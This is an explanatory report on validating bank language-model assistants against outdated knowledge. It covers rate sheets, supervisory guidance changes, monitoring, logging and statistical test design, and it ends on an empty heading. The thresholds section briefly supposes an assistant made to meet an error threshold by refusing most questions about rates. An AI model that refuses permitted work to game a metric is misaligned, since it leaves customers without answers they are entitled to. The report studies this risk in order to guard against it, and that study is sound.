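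Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, a position paper from the Italian consulting firm Prometeia, treat the search index as part of what the model effectively knows. They also want validators to check that developers have documented their assumptions. For the compliance assistant, one sentence would be enough: "When documents and training disagree, the answer follows the document in force on the as-of date." Once this assumption is in writing, it is harder to approve the assistant without testing whether the assumption holds.

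### Outcomes analysis

A bank can compare predicted loan defaults with actual ones. But when an assistant tells a compliance officer that SR 11-7 applies, no later outcome shows whether the answer was right, so the bank has to check it against the current document.

The result is then only as good as the document. If the test team takes its answer key from the same library that the savings chatbot searches, and the library still lists an outdated rate of 4.10% as current, the chatbot's answer of 4.10% is marked correct. The key should come from a separate source, such as the core banking system for the rate or the Federal Reserve's website for the guidance. The interest that the bank pays into customers' accounts is a real outcome, and comparing it with the chatbot's answers is probably as close as a text assistant can get to traditional back-testing. Complaints are also real outcomes, but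 customers who never learn the right rate have no reason to complain.

If an assistant gave an analyst a company's original revenue figure before the company restated it, the answer was right. A validator who grades that answer against today's filings would mark it wrong and might try to fix a system that works. Unless the question specifies another as-of date, the validator should grade each answer against the records as they stood when the assistant gave it.

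Older measures of text quality are also a poor fit. *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs* (Flanagan, Das and colleagues, 2025), from the bank BNY and Carnegie Mellon University, says that earlier machine learning metrics often fail to carry over to generative work and that firms often add expert judgment. For example, if the right answer is "The rate on your savings account is 3.60%" and the chatbot writes 4.10%, a word-overlap measure gives a score of 87.5%, because seven of the eight words match. An expert would catch the error only if they knew the current rate.

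### Ongoing monitoring

Traditional monitoring looks for signs of change in a model's inputs, outputs or accuracy. "SR 11-7" was the right answer to the compliance officer's question on 16 April 2026 and the wrong answer a day later, although neither the model nor its code had changed. *A Distributional Framework* suggests that a material change in a model's responses may be a warning sign. Here the warning sign is that the model kept giving the same answer, so a dashboard of answer patterns would show nothing unusual.

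*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) criticizes model risk management (MRM) for its mostly unstated assumption that a validated model produces stable and auditable outputs between reviews. Stable outputs can be a fault when a model's knowledge is outdated, because the model may keep giving the same answer after the correct answer has changed.

A bank can deal with this by monitoring rules and products as well as the model. Someone keeps a calendar of effective dates, and each date triggers a test. The gain over periodic review is easy to estimate. Suppose customers ask a chatbot about a rate $q$ times a day, the chatbot gives the old rate in a share $f$ of its answers after a change, and the bank reviews it every $T$ days. If the change comes at a random point between reviews and the next review catches the error, the expected number of wrong answers is

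$$\frac{q\,f\,T}{2}.$$

With 200 questions a day and a hypothetical failure rate of 5%, the model would give 1,825 wrong answers under annual review and about 456 under quarterly review. A test on the morning of the change would reduce that to a few.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest user feedback as another monitoring measure. It should work well for confusing or irrelevant replies but poorly for outdated ones, since few users will report an old rate that looks plausible.

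### Vendor models

A vendor's update can change a hosted model's trained knowledge even if the bank changes nothing. Moving the compliance assistant from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2, which has a later training cutoff, would probably improve its answers about current guidance. But the newer model could do worse when asked whether a 2023 validation met the guidance of the time, if it applies SR 26-2 to that validation. Payzun and colleagues warn that a newer model can score higher on benchmarks while its refusals, citations or sensitivity to prompts change.

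A bank can check for unannounced model updates with a short list of closed-book questions about facts that changed on known dates. It asks each question several times a day because answers vary at random, and a lasting shift in the answers suggests that the vendor has changed the model. The answers also give a rough idea of the model's knowledge cutoff, which some vendors don't publish. These checks don't replace a contractual right to notice, because an update could change how the model uses documents without changing its closed-book answers.

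### One model, many uses

A credit score usually has a narrow purpose, so approving the score and approving its use are nearly the same decision. One language model can quote savings rates, summarize filings and answer questions about supervisory guidance, so a general approval would reveal little about how well it does each task. The model might follow a rate sheet reliably but still cite SR 11-7 even when its input includes SR 26-2. Firms should therefore approve a model separately for each use, meaning a task with particular users, documents and instructions.

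In SR 26-2, the agencies advise banks that extend a model to a new purpose to consider further analysis of that purpose and to review their existing controls. But a customer can extend a chatbot's purpose in one sentence. If someone asks the savings chatbot about mortgages and the library has no mortgage documents, the model may answer from its training.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend locking the software to the approved task and keeping records of interactions so that the bank can investigate misuse. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may also document what a system is not designed to do under the OCC's framework for examiners. For the savings chatbot, this could be a list of excluded products that ordinary software checks before the model runs. Each use should have its own entry in the bank's inventory, linked to the shared model, so that staff can find every affected assistant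 when the vendor updates that model.

### When to test again

Payzun and colleagues treat a new language model, embedding model, search method, prompt template or guardrail as a controlled change that should trigger tests against accepted cases, known failures and high-risk scenarios. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also call for tests when a data source changes, and periodically even when nothing has changed. In a RAG system, every new document changes the data source, so a full retest each time would be impractical. The table gives an approach that requires less work.

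| Change | Main danger | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| One document replaces or amends another | The old fact survives in the index or in the model's answers | Questions about that document, for dates before and after the change |
| The bank rebuilds the index or changes the embedding model | The search misses current versions or returns old ones | Search tests on documents with several versions |
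| Someone edits the prompt | The model relies on documents more or less than before | All conflict questions |
| The vendor changes the model | Trained knowledge and use of documents both change | All conflict questions, with and without documents |
| A rule changes but no document arrives | The library is out of date | A comparison of the library with the issuer's website |
| A new group of users or a new purpose | Questions fall outside the approved documents | A separate approval with its own questions |

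A missing document is the easiest of these to overlook because nothing in the bank's own systems changes. Someone outside the technical team, probably in compliance or product management, has to report the new rule.

When a test fails, the bank can replay the question to find the cause. Payzun and colleagues suggest rerunning tasks with retrieval turned off, with fixed passages or with another model version. If the chatbot answers 4.10% in normal use but 3.60% when staff place the right sheet in its input, the search or the library is probably at fault. If it still answers 4.10% with the right sheet, the problem is probably in the model or the prompt.

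The bank can also test a new model version in shadow mode, in which the new version answers real questions but only the test team sees its replies. A canary release then gives the new version to a small share of users. Neither method will reveal much about outdated answers unless some questions concern recent changes, so the bank should add such questions itself.

### Switching answers on the effective date

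In the savings example, the bank loaded the 3.40% sheet on 4 December 2026, and the rate applies from 15 December. Between those dates, staff can rehearse the change on a test copy of the chatbot. They set the date to 14 December and check that the answer is 3.60%, then set it to 15 December and check for 3.40%. On 15 December, the date filter switches to the new rate and an automatic test queries the live chatbot for that day's rate.

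A customer can still get the old rate even if the filter works. Some systems store and reuse answers to common questions, so the software should delete stored answers about savings rates at the switch. An open conversation may also contain the old rate. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, models followed a document less often when the conversation already included their own earlier answer. A customer who asks at 11:50 p.m. and again at 12:10 a.m. could therefore get 3.60% twice. Having the software insert the rate avoids this, as does starting a new conversation.

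Effective dates also change. A court might stay a disclosure rule the day before it takes effect, so the staff who maintain the records should be able to update its date without waiting for the next software release.

### Records for reconstructing an answer

If a customer complains in March about a rate the chatbot quoted in December, the bank needs to know what was in the model's input. Payzun and colleagues want logs to include the prompt or its identifier, references to the retrieved passages, the model and data versions, tool calls and errors. A reference is enough only if the bank keeps the version it points to. If someone saves a new rate sheet as "savings-rates.pdf" over the old one, a log entry with that file name no longer identifies the sheet the model used. The log should also include the as-of date the software assumed and the start and end dates for each passage, because any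 of these could have been wrong.

Asking the question again is a poor substitute, since answers vary randomly and the vendor may have retired the model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend documenting every setting that controls the randomness, which helps most when the bank runs the model itself. When exact replication is impossible, they suggest measuring how much the answers vary.

Full logs often make the diagnosis quick. If the retrieved passages list only 3.60%, for example, the old rate probably came from the model's training or from earlier in the conversation. The logs contain customers' questions, so the bank also has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

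### Human review and suspension

The OCC's framework suggests that banks may document in advance which circumstances require human review or suspension. According to Morrison Foerster, "human-in-the-loop" generally means that a person approves an output before anyone uses it, while "human-on-the-loop" means that a person actively monitors the system and can intervene. Prior approval is realistic for the compliance assistant, because the officer can check the Federal Reserve's website before relying on an answer. For a public chatbot with thousands of conversations a day, a bank will usually have to rely on monitoring.

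Reviewers need the source's effective date and a list of recent changes. Requiring review makes sense when two documents in force contradict each other, when a complaint involves several dates, or when the answer depends on a rule that changed in the past month.

The bank should be able to suspend one topic without turning off the whole chatbot. If the live test on 15 December returns 3.60%, staff can turn off rate answers and send customers to the rate page, while the chatbot continues to explain how to open an account. One failure is enough to justify this, because many customers will ask the same question and could get the same wrong rate. Staff should also turn off rate answers if a sheet fails to load or the model is updated without notice. Bhattacharyya and colleagues want monitoring plans to include thresholds and actions for poor performance. For rates that change at midnight, the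 plan should also name someone who is on duty then and has the authority to turn the answers off.

### What two published frameworks test

Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who work at Wells Fargo but write in their own capacity, organized their tests around SR 11-7, which was still in force in March 2025. They list six areas to review under conceptual soundness, including data quality, explainability and comparison with other models, and five under outcomes analysis: performance, robustness, weak spots, hallucination (false but plausible output) and toxic language. For RAG, they measure how fully the retrieved passages support the statements in an answer (faithfulness) and whether the passages and the answer are relevant to the question.

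They describe three automatic checks for hallucination. One uses a model to judge whether the answer contradicts the source text. Another generates several answers and looks for inconsistencies between them. A third has a model write questions about the key facts in an answer, answer them independently and compare the results. To test robustness, they suggest changing the input in ways that keep its meaning, such as misspelling words or reordering passages. The table shows how each check would probably treat an outdated answer, judging from how the check works.

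| Check | The model ignores the current document | The model repeats an outdated document |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the passages | Low score | High score |
| Contradiction with the source | Flags the answer | Passes it |
| Several answers compared | Passes it if the model always gives the old fact | Passes it if the model always gives the old fact |
| Independent verification questions | May pass it, if the model answers from the same trained knowledge | May flag it, if the model learned the newer fact |
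| Changes that keep the meaning | Passes it if the answer stays the same | Passes it if the answer stays the same |

Faithfulness and contradiction checks would catch some knowledge conflicts, but they can't show whether the model relied on its training or misread the passage. To isolate the cause, a validator needs the model's closed-book answer (its answer without the document), which the paper doesn't include. The validator also needs to change the fact in the document and check that the answer changes too, which is the opposite of the suggested robustness test.

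Mao and colleagues, most of whom work at Citigroup but write in their own capacity, published their Generative AI Control Framework after SR 26-2. The framework begins with four conditions that a use of AI must meet before the bank deploys it. The AI must have no independent authority over matters such as credit or compliance, the bank must be able to tie the use to an approved policy or process, the AI's role must have clear limits, and people must be able to oversee it.

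Uses that pass the gate get a risk rating based on how close they are to business decisions and how much they could harm consumers. The bank then checks the evidence supplied to the model, including whether it is the current approved document. Finally, it measures qualities of the output such as accuracy, completeness, citation accuracy and traceability to a source.

Mao and colleagues rate summaries of credit policy for internal users as moderate risk, and would probably rate the compliance assistant similarly. They require a person to approve customer-facing messages before use, so the savings chatbot would fail. A bank could justify an exception under stricter governance, but by default the approval requirement would rule out most public chatbots.

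Checking for a current document improves on faithfulness tests alone. Mao and colleagues also recognize that models fill gaps with general knowledge, and they cite research on knowledge conflict, but they propose no test in which a document and trained knowledge disagree. Their definition of hallucination could also exclude an outdated answer. It covers content that the supplied evidence, external knowledge sources or verified business information doesn't support, and many external sources support "SR 11-7".

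Neither framework isolates the conflict. Payzun and colleagues come closer with their replay tests, which run a question once with retrieval turned off and again with fixed passages, giving the two answers needed for the comparison. But they propose the tests to separate the base model's performance from the system's, and don't apply them to facts that have changed.

### Is extended model risk management enough?

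The argument that banks can extend existing MRM has four premises:

1. An outdated answer comes from a model error or from misuse of a sound model, and MRM exists to limit both.
2. The basic tasks of MRM don't depend on the technology. Any system can have a stated purpose, tested assumptions, a standard for its outputs, monitoring and independent critics.
3. Where a concept doesn't fit as written, banks can adapt it, for example by testing behavior in place of reading coefficients.
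4. Banks already have the staff, inventories and committees for this work.

Harker's view that examiners already have usable tools is close to this position. The OCC (2026) also leans toward it, since one component of its examiner framework is titled "Model Risk Management Extensions".

The weakest premise is that banks can adapt the concepts successfully. Each adaptation is plausible, but the papers above propose procedures without reporting how often they caught outdated answers in a working bank. Existing validation staff may also lack the legal and product knowledge to spot an outdated answer.

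The argument that extended MRM is still not enough has different premises:

1. MRM approves a model at one point in time and relies on that approval until the next review.
2. The right answer can change on any day, and so can the documents, prompt and model.
3. No set of test questions covers every way that users might ask.
4. The most important controls, such as dated records and live filters, belong to people outside MRM.

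If all four are true, a past approval is weak evidence about today's answer, and validators alone can't fix that.

The premise about approval fits SR 11-7 better than current guidance. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* traces the practice mainly to SR 11-7, and SR 26-2 has since dropped the annual review. Banks have also long validated models whose inputs change all day, such as those that price bonds from market data. Unlike a pricing formula, which has to use the price it receives, a language model can disregard the rate sheet in its input. A model that may ignore a change is new for MRM, so the main question is whether tests can show that it rarely does.

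The premise about test questions is true, but it supports only a modest conclusion. *A Distributional Framework* still treats testing before launch as valuable and recommends adding continuous validation and runtime controls, which are checks made while the system is in use. It also treats financial institutions' MRM frameworks as a useful reference, which is consistent with extending them.

For outdated answers, the most serious objection is that validators usually don't control the records. A date filter works only if product managers and lawyers record effective dates, and they rarely report to the head of model risk. The Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman expects "other risk-management and governance practices" to support generative and agentic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. Whether a bank calls this work extended MRM matters little, as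 long as someone can block a launch because the rate sheets have no dates. Extending the validators' checklist won't be enough if they may comment only on the model, but it probably will be for an assistant that only answers questions if their authority also covers documents and software.

Even then, each bank validates only its own systems. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that many AI agents built on one model share a risk that doesn't shrink as their number grows. The variance of an average gives a simple version of the idea. If $N$ banks' error rates each have variance $v$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

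$$v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right),$$

which approaches $\rho v$ as $N$ grows. With independent errors it would approach zero.

Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve System writing in their own capacity, call the paper preliminary and its numbers illustrative. They are mainly concerned with agents that take consequential, sometimes irreversible actions. A wrong savings rate is usually easier to correct, and each bank can supply its own documents, so the case for new safeguards is weaker here. But on 17 April 2026, every assistant whose model had an earlier cutoff became prone to the same wrong answer about model risk guidance. A validator who compared results with another bank using the same model could have found the agreement reassuring. Supervisors are better placed to notice such a pattern because they can compare assistants across many banks.

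## Designing a validation test for outdated knowledge

A validator can test for outdated knowledge using a test copy of the bank's assistant and a list of facts that have changed.

### The procedure

1. List facts that have changed, with the old value, the new value, the date of the change and an official source for each value.
2. Ask the model each question without documents (the closed-book test) and save its answers.
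3. Put the current document in the input and ask again.
4. Ask again with both versions, with the old version alone, and with no document.
5. Ask the complete assistant, with its search turned on, and save the passages it retrieves.

Most of the test facts should be ones that changed after the model's training cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have learned the new values. A few changes from the months before the cutoff are also worth including, because the old values probably still appear more often than the new ones in the training text.

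In the closed-book test, the validator turns off web access and document search and tries several wordings of each question. If the model gives the old value, adding the current document creates a knowledge conflict. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) followed this procedure in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They dropped questions that the model already answered correctly and those where its wrong answer didn't contradict the document. For example, the answer "the Federal Reserve's guidance" is too vague to conflict with SR 26-2. A bank should still use the dropped questions in the later steps, because an old document can mislead a model that had no old value of its own.

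The table shows what the assistant should do with each input when someone asks about today.

| Documents in the input | Right response | What a wrong response suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | The new value | The model kept its old answer or misread the document |
| Both versions, in either order | The new value | The model can't tell which version applies |
| Old version, marked with its end date | A statement that the document has expired | The model repeats expired text |
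| None | A refusal | The model fills the gap from its training |

The validator should also run the test using the old version without its end date. If the assistant then repeats the old value, the bank's records are mostly at fault.

The run with no documents resembles the closed-book test, in which the validator asks the model to answer from memory. But the later run uses the bank's normal instructions, which are supposed to stop the model from doing that.

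### Four matched questions

An assistant can score well on changed facts by using a shortcut, such as rejecting every document more than a year old. That rule would correctly reject SR 11-7 in December 2026, but it would also reject many policies still in force. Shah and colleagues designed four matched items to expose such shortcuts in models that check other models' answers. The items also work for an assistant if each question names a source and asks whether it is the right one. In these examples, the SR letters are real and the loan agreement is invented.

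| Item | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Old source | On 5 December 2026, is SR 11-7 the Federal Reserve's current guidance on model risk? | No, SR 26-2 replaced it |
| Successor | On 5 December 2026, is SR 26-2 the Federal Reserve's current guidance on model risk? | Yes |
| Old source at an earlier date | On 1 June 2023, was SR 11-7 the Federal Reserve's current guidance on model risk? | Yes |
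| Updated source | Does the 2024 loan agreement, whose interest margin changed in 2025, still set the borrower's reporting duties? | Yes |

Both versions should be in the input for all four questions. The next table shows how an assistant would do if it relied on a single shortcut.

| Shortcut | Old source | Successor | Earlier date | Updated source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every source | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
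| Reject every source | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Reject every old source | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Reject a source if a newer one existed on the date in question | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

An assistant that accepts every source gets 75% of these questions right. The validator should therefore report how often the assistant gets all four right, which random guessing would achieve only one time in 16.

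An answer with the right verdict shouldn't count if its explanation is false. For example, "No, because SR 11-7 applies only to insurers" gives the right verdict on the old source for a false reason. Shah and colleagues give credit only when the stated reason is that a newer document replaced the old one.

The updated source is the hardest item to write, because it has to look like a real replacement. Shah and colleagues chose theirs to resemble the real replacements in title, topic, dates and length. A bank could use an amendment with the same title as the original agreement.

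### Four measures and one safeguard

Let $N_C$ be the number of knowledge conflicts, meaning questions where the model gave the old value in the closed-book test and then received the current document. If $F$ of its answers agree with the document and $O$ repeat the old value, then

$$\text{context-following rate}=\frac{F}{N_C},\qquad \text{old-answer rate}=\frac{O}{N_C}.$$

Let $N_B$ be the number of questions asked with both versions in the input, and $V$ the number of answers taken from the version that didn't apply on the as-of date. Let $N_U$ be the number of questions that the input can't answer, and $R$ the number of those that the assistant refuses. Then

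$$\text{wrong-version rate}=\frac{V}{N_B},\qquad \text{correct refusal rate}=\frac{R}{N_U}.$$

In a hypothetical test with 200 conflicts, 184 answers follow the document (a context-following rate of 92%) and 6 repeat the old value (an old-answer rate of 3%). The other 10 answers (5%) are refusals or new errors.

A model may abandon its old answer and still fail to give the document's answer. In tests by Kortukov and colleagues, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral kept their old answer in about 2% of conflicts on average and gave the document's answer in about 77%. In the other 21%, the document changed their answer, but the new answer was wrong. A validator who reported only the old-answer rate would miss these errors.

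To calculate the wrong-version rate, the validator needs both the outdated and the current answer to each question. Ouyang and colleagues label both in their benchmark. Checking that the number appears in the source isn't enough. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten small open models on retrieving figures from company filings, each with a page number and an exact quotation. Depending on the model and setup, 16 to 167 answers per 1,000 gave a wrong value but passed every automatic check. In the simplest setup, 30% of these errors used a figure from the right line but the wrong period or column, for example a genuine quotation with a figure from a different year.

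The correct refusal rate can mislead on its own, because an assistant that refuses everything scores 100%. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, a 2026 study of how models use supplied passages, one version of a small Llama model refused 96.7% of the questions it should have refused, but also 95.6% of those it could have answered. The validator should also report the share of answerable questions that the assistant refuses.

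### Separating retrieval errors from generation errors

A retrieval error occurs when the current document doesn't reach the model. A generation error occurs when it does and the model still answers wrongly. If the document arrives for a share $r$ of questions, the total error rate is

$$E=(1-r)\,e_0+r\,e_1,$$

where $e_0$ is the error rate without the document and $e_1$ the error rate with it. Suppose, with invented figures, that $r$ is 90%, $e_0$ is 60% and $e_1$ is 2%. The total is then 6% + 1.8% = 7.8%. A perfect model would still leave the assistant with an error rate of 6%, so the bank should fix the search first.

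In *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, Du and Tang (2025) asked six models 432 questions about company filings and counted an answer as correct only if its citations supported every figure it needed. The models scored 47.2% with passages from keyword search and 99.5% with only the necessary facts. Missing facts explain only part of this gap, because the search had found all the necessary facts for 82.4% of the questions. Input length doesn't explain the rest, because the models scored 99.8% when Du and Tang padded the necessary facts with other text from the same filing, to about the length of the search results.

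Du and Tang attribute the gap to the difficulty of locating the facts and reconstructing tables. A rate sheet could cause the same problem if the software separates the rates from their column headings. The validator should therefore read the exact text that the model received. If a careful person couldn't answer the question from that text, the bank should fix how it extracts text from documents before it attributes the error to the model.

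A generation error that matches the closed-book answer probably came from trained knowledge. The evidence is weaker if the old value also appears in the passage, as "SR 11-7" does in SR 26-2, because the model may have copied the wrong name.

### Real changes and edited documents

A validator can take real documents from before and after a change, or edit a document to include an invented value. Editing is quicker and works before any real change has happened. Yu and colleagues argue that it also isolates the model's behavior from the quality of the search, because the tester controls the passage. The invented 3.15% rate works well for the savings chatbot because no older sheet contains that figure.

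Company filings are much harder to edit convincingly because their figures depend on one another. Suppose a tester changes revenue from $500 million to $470 million but leaves the costs, profit and growth rate unchanged. A model that answers "$500 million" might be repeating what it learned in training, or it might have inferred the original revenue from the other figures.

A real restatement changes other lines too, which a test that edits only one number would miss. *Reclassified to Conform*, a 2026 study of changes between filings, describes an amended annual report in which the online pharmacy PetMed Express listed sales tax payable separately. The new lines added up to more than the one they replaced, and total current liabilities rose by the difference.

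*Reading Is Not Using*, a 2026 experiment on using AI to research annual reports, shows how much care a good edit takes. The researchers inserted invented risk disclosures into the reports of twelve US companies and checked each one against the financial statements, notes, legal proceedings and other sections. They discarded any disclosure that would have required a change elsewhere in the filing, a rule that few edits to a company's total revenue would meet.

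Du and Tang also replaced figures from filings with invented ones and left the originals in the input as decoys, for example by labeling them as belonging to an earlier period. The models gave the invented figure 99.5% of the time. This is encouraging, but the input was a short packet of facts that Du and Tang say wasn't a fully consistent financial statement. They had to drop one of the 100 questions because the random replacement implied that a company's liabilities were more than 60 times its assets.

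Tests that use edited documents can overstate how often a model keeps its outdated answer. Kortukov and colleagues used real documents, and their three main models kept the old answer in only 0.1–6.2% of conflicts. The share reached much higher levels in early experiments by Longpre and colleagues, who substituted different answers into the documents. The models differed too, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The two models they tested often moved away from an artificial passage that contradicted a claim, but rarely from one that a search engine had returned.

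Edited documents can also make the task too easy if the tester replaces every mention of the old answer, because real documents often still contain it. Kortukov and colleagues found that models kept the old answer more often when it also appeared in the document. The increase was 2 to 11 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and Mixtral. When they added the old answer below the passage, under the label "Unrelated text", the share of questions on which Llama 2 7B kept the old answer rose from 1.4% to 12.5% on one question set.

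A sensible validator would use real changes to estimate error rates for regulations and filings, and edited sheets for simple values such as rates and fees. Original and amended annual reports are a good source of real changes. Software can take the answers from the machine-readable tags that companies attach to their figures, as Nandula did, but someone should check the answers. *Reclassified to Conform* reports that in Palantir's 2021 annual report, each 2020 financing figure appeared under the tag of the line above it.

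### Why a random sample misses the problem

Suppose customers ask an assistant 50,000 questions a month. In this invented example, 2% of the questions involve a changed fact, and the assistant answers 5% of those wrongly. The number of wrong answers is

$$50{,}000\times 0.02\times 0.05=50.$$

Those 50 customers may have a serious complaint, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. A random sample of 500 questions would include about 10 on changed facts and an average of 0.5 errors caused by outdated knowledge. The chance that it contains none of these errors is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%.

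Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend representative samples. If the bank has no labels for dividing its questions, they suggest grouping similar texts by their embeddings and sampling from each group. This covers topics well, but it would put questions about changed and unchanged savings rates in the same group. It is better to divide the questions using the list of changed facts. A validator could test 300 questions about changed facts and 200 about everything else, then weight the two error rates by 2% and 98% to estimate the overall rate.

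### How many tests are enough

If the true error rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the validator needs enough tests that an assistant with a 1% error rate would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

$$0.99^n\le 0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1.$$

The answer is therefore 299 tests with no errors. The same calculation gives the numbers for other limits.

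| Error rate to rule out | Independent tests needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The usual formula for a margin of error fails when every answer is right. It relies on the variation between results, and with no variation it gives a margin of zero, whether the model answered 10 questions or 10,000. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a 2025 position paper, warns against this kind of formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

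One error in 299 tests raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%. A validator who wants to allow one error and still rule out an error rate of 1% needs 473 tests, and should choose that number before starting. Adding questions until the assistant passes would invalidate the 95% confidence level. After a repair, the validator should use new questions, because developers may have fixed only the answers that failed.

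### Related questions are not independent

Ten questions about the same rule change provide much less information than questions about ten different changes, because the assistant will probably get them all right or all wrong. For example, if the questions are about the move from SR 11-7 to SR 26-2, it will probably miss all ten when the new letter is missing from the library and answer all ten correctly when the letter is there and the model follows it. Such groups are easy to create by accident. Prior and colleagues found that 39 of their 312 accepted questions were duplicates, which used a different story to test the same amendment as another question.

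Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. For $m$ questions about each change and a correlation $\rho$ between their results, it is

$$D=1+(m-1)\rho,$$

and $n$ questions provide about as much information as $n/D$ independent ones. Take an invented test with 300 questions, ten about each of 30 rule changes, and a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the test is worth about 55 independent questions. With no errors, it rules out an error rate of roughly 5.3%, not 1%.

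*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this loss on math problems that differ only in details such as names and numbers. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between draws. With ten versions of each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation was about 0.74 for these problems but about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same code repository. Ten wordings of one question about SR 26-2 are probably more like the math problems.

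*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors that account for such groups, and found that they can be three times as large as ordinary ones. But this correction needs variation in the results and a reasonable number of groups. If the assistant makes no errors, the validator can't estimate the correlation from the test. Qiu estimates it from earlier results, and a bank could do the same with a pilot. Without a pilot, the cautious choice is to count each rule change as a single test.

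A bank may not have 299 relevant changes to test. If only 40 relevant facts have changed since the cutoff, the validator should test all 40. That gives a fairly complete picture of those changes, but 40 is a small sample for predicting how the assistant will handle the next one.

### Repeated runs and new model versions

In the earlier example, the assistant cites SR 11-7 in 12% of its answers to one question, so a single run will miss the error 88% of the time. Five runs will reveal it at least once about 47% of the time, and 20 runs about 92% of the time.

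*LLM Output Drift*, a 2025 study of financial tasks, ran each request 16 times under each condition. Temperature controls how much randomness the software allows. At a temperature of 0.2, RAG answers were only 25–75% consistent, and one large model was 12.5% consistent even at zero. Answers can state the same fact in different words, so a validator should compare the rate or rule in each answer.

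Repeated runs don't count as extra independent tests. Miller separates the variance of an average score into a part $V_q$ that comes from the choice of questions and a part $V_r$ that comes from randomness in the answers. With $n$ questions and $K$ runs of each, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_q+\frac{V_r}{K}\right).$$

Repeating a question reduces only the uncertainty caused by randomness in the model's answers. Asking one question 299 times gives a precise estimate for that question but almost no information about other rule changes.

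Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to make results steadier. The test should use the same settings as the live assistant, because at a temperature of zero the old answer with a 12% chance might disappear from the test, but customers would still see it if the live assistant ran at a higher temperature.

When a vendor releases a new model, the validator should compare the old and new versions on the same full list of questions. Comparing only their context-following rates can mislead. The newer model's training data may already include most of the changes, so fewer questions produce a conflict, and those that still do may be harder. Its context-following rate could therefore fall even though it gives fewer wrong answers overall.

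Miller recommends comparing the two versions question by question, which usually gives a more precise result than comparing their averages. With small samples, the validator can use an exact test restricted to the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. If all these differences favor the same version, six are enough to reach the usual 5% significance level ($2\times(1/2)^6\approx 3.1\%$), but five are not (6.3%). A bank shouldn't ignore three new errors about savings rates just because they are too few to be statistically significant.

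### The savings chatbot

Acceptance thresholds should depend on how much harm an error could cause. Bhattacharyya and colleagues similarly base a model's risk rating on how much the business relies on the model's output and on the consequences of an error. The thresholds below are invented.

| Use | Main protection | Highest acceptable error rate on changed facts | Independent tests needed, with no errors |
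|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts for internal training | An expert edits every draft | 10% | 29 |
| Compliance assistant | An officer checks the source | 5% | 59 |
| Public answers about branch services | Customers can easily correct a mistake | 1% | 299 |
| Public answers about savings rates | None before the customer acts | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The bank should also limit needless refusals, perhaps to 5% for the savings chatbot. Otherwise developers could meet the error threshold by making the chatbot refuse most questions about rates.

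Suppose the invented bank has 40 savings products and tests the chatbot on 5 December 2026. For the account in the running example, the correct rate is 3.60% for today, 4.10% for a complaint about June and 3.40% for someone who plans to open an account on 20 December. The matched questions are whether 4.10% is right today, whether 3.60% is right today and whether 4.10% was right in June. The updated source is a 2025 fee schedule in which the bank has since changed one fee, and the test question is about a different fee.

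In the closed-book test, the model gives the bank's old rate for one product and has no rate for the other 39. Trained knowledge is therefore a small risk here. With both rate sheets in the input, the chatbot gives the old rate for three of the 40 products, a wrong-version rate of 7.5%. After the bank turns on its date filter, the complete assistant makes no errors.

That result is good but far from enough to meet the threshold. Even 40 independent tests with no errors would rule out only error rates above about 7.2%. These tests aren't independent, because all 40 rates come from the same sheet and changed on the same day, so they are closer to one test of the bank's update process.

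The bank can't realistically collect 2,995 independent rate changes. It could generate thousands of edited sheets, but they would share a layout and leave out problems such as late loading. It would be better to have ordinary software insert the rate. The validator can then rehearse each change for all 40 products. The language model would still need to identify the product and the date the customer means, so the remaining tests should focus on questions such as "What will I earn if I open the account after Christmas?"

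## Using a second model to check whether an answer is current

These tests produce many answers to grade. Even the compliance assistant's 59 questions, each asked 20 times with each of four inputs, produce 4,720 answers. Firms therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or checks another model's answers. *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025), an account by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) of trials at ten banks, presents judges as a way to get human-like evaluation at scale. One bank used a judge to compare successive versions of a small model on 500 news articles.

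In the account's sample instructions, a judge model rates a chatbot's reply from 1 to 5 on each of fairness, stereotyping and inclusivity. A bank could use the same method to check whether a reply is up to date. It could also run the judge in the live assistant to check each answer before the customer sees it, but this adds a model call and some delay to every answer.

The judge also has a training cutoff. If its training data ended before 17 April 2026 and the assistant cites SR 11-7, the judge may pass the answer because it learned the same outdated fact. In experiments, giving the judge the right answer, or a record of which documents are in force, only partly fixed this problem.

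### When the answer key contradicts the judge's training

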